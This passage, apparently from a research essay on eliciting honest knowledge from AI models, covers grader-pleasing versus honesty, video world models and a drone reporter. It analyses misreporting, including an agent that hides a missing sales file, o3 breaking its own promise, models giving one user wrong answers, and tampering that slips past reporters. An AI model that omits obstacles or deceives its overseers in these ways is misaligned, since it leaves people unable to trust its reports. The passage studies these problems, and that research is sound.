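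But telling the truth is a general strategy too. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that OpenAI mixed a small amount of training on truthfulness, humility and similar traits into its usual reinforcement learning. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, which covered honesty and deception among other things. Training on health questions alone also improved results on tests of deception. Varied training might therefore spread honesty as readily as grader-pleasing. Which spreads faster would depend on how often the graders are wrong. The benchmarks cannot show whether the model learned to be honest or to please graders, because someone had to be able to grade the answers.

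### Obstacles left out of the report

A model can also mislead people by leaving something out. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to add up a year's sales from twelve monthly files. The agent finds that one file is missing, adds up the other eleven and reports the total without mentioning the gap. The total is correct for those eleven months, but readers will take it for the whole year's sales.

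The agent met the obstacle while working, so an instruction to list anything that blocked its work might be enough to make it report the problem. The omission alone would not show why the agent left the problem out. A report that mentions no problems may score better in training, or the agent may not have considered the missing file worth mentioning. Researchers could count such omissions only if they knew about the problem, as in a test where they had removed the files themselves.

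### From text to the physical world

In most of these experiments, the model probably knew the answer. The late version of o3 broke a promise it had made itself. The models that gave Bob wrong answers answered everyone else correctly. This is less clear for the addition task, because the untrained model agreed with users so readily that we can infer little from its answers about whether it had checked the sums, though one-digit sums should be easy for it. These results are therefore good evidence about whether models report what they know, but weak evidence about whether they know the things an overseer would ask about.

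With a model of the physical world, it is a much more serious possibility that the model lacks the information being asked for. The transformer that predicted orbits accurately had not learned the forces behind them, so better questions would not have elicited them. A video predictor might similarly track how a stone looks without representing what it is made of. Dingeto's comparison with unknown items would help here, but it would have to be redesigned for a model that does not take questions as input.

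Elicitation is also easier with language models because they learned from text in which people say true things about diamonds, promises and wind, so the words already connect to whatever the model represents. Højmark and colleagues relied on this when they assumed that a capable model has its own concepts of a user, a developer and a grader. A predictor trained on video has no words, so engineers would have to teach it to connect words to what it represents, using examples that people can label.

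Friedl and colleagues give an example closer to the physical case. A drone navigates with a camera and a laser scanner, and a person receives both feeds. The person can see the scanner's point cloud but can't interpret it, while the drone may be able to tell the size and distance of every object. Engineers could measure some of the objects with a tape, train the drone to report those measurements, and test it on other objects they had measured but kept out of training. This would show whether the drone also reports accurately on objects nobody happened to measure, but not what it would report if something had interfered with both the scanner and the tape.

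In a world model, the pressure to please graders would begin when engineers train a reporter on people's answers or use reinforcement learning to turn the predictor into an agent. Training a predictor on recorded video doesn't create this pressure, because the target is whatever the camera recorded. Once either of those later steps begins, the argument of Friedl and colleagues applies in full, because it concerns what the feedback can depend on, whether the model is trained on words or video.

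The recovery rates are much less likely to carry over, and they would be too low even if they did. Dingeto's best rate on quiz-like questions was 87%. A reporter with that rate and independent errors would miss at least one of the SmartVault's ten tampering plans about 75% of the time.
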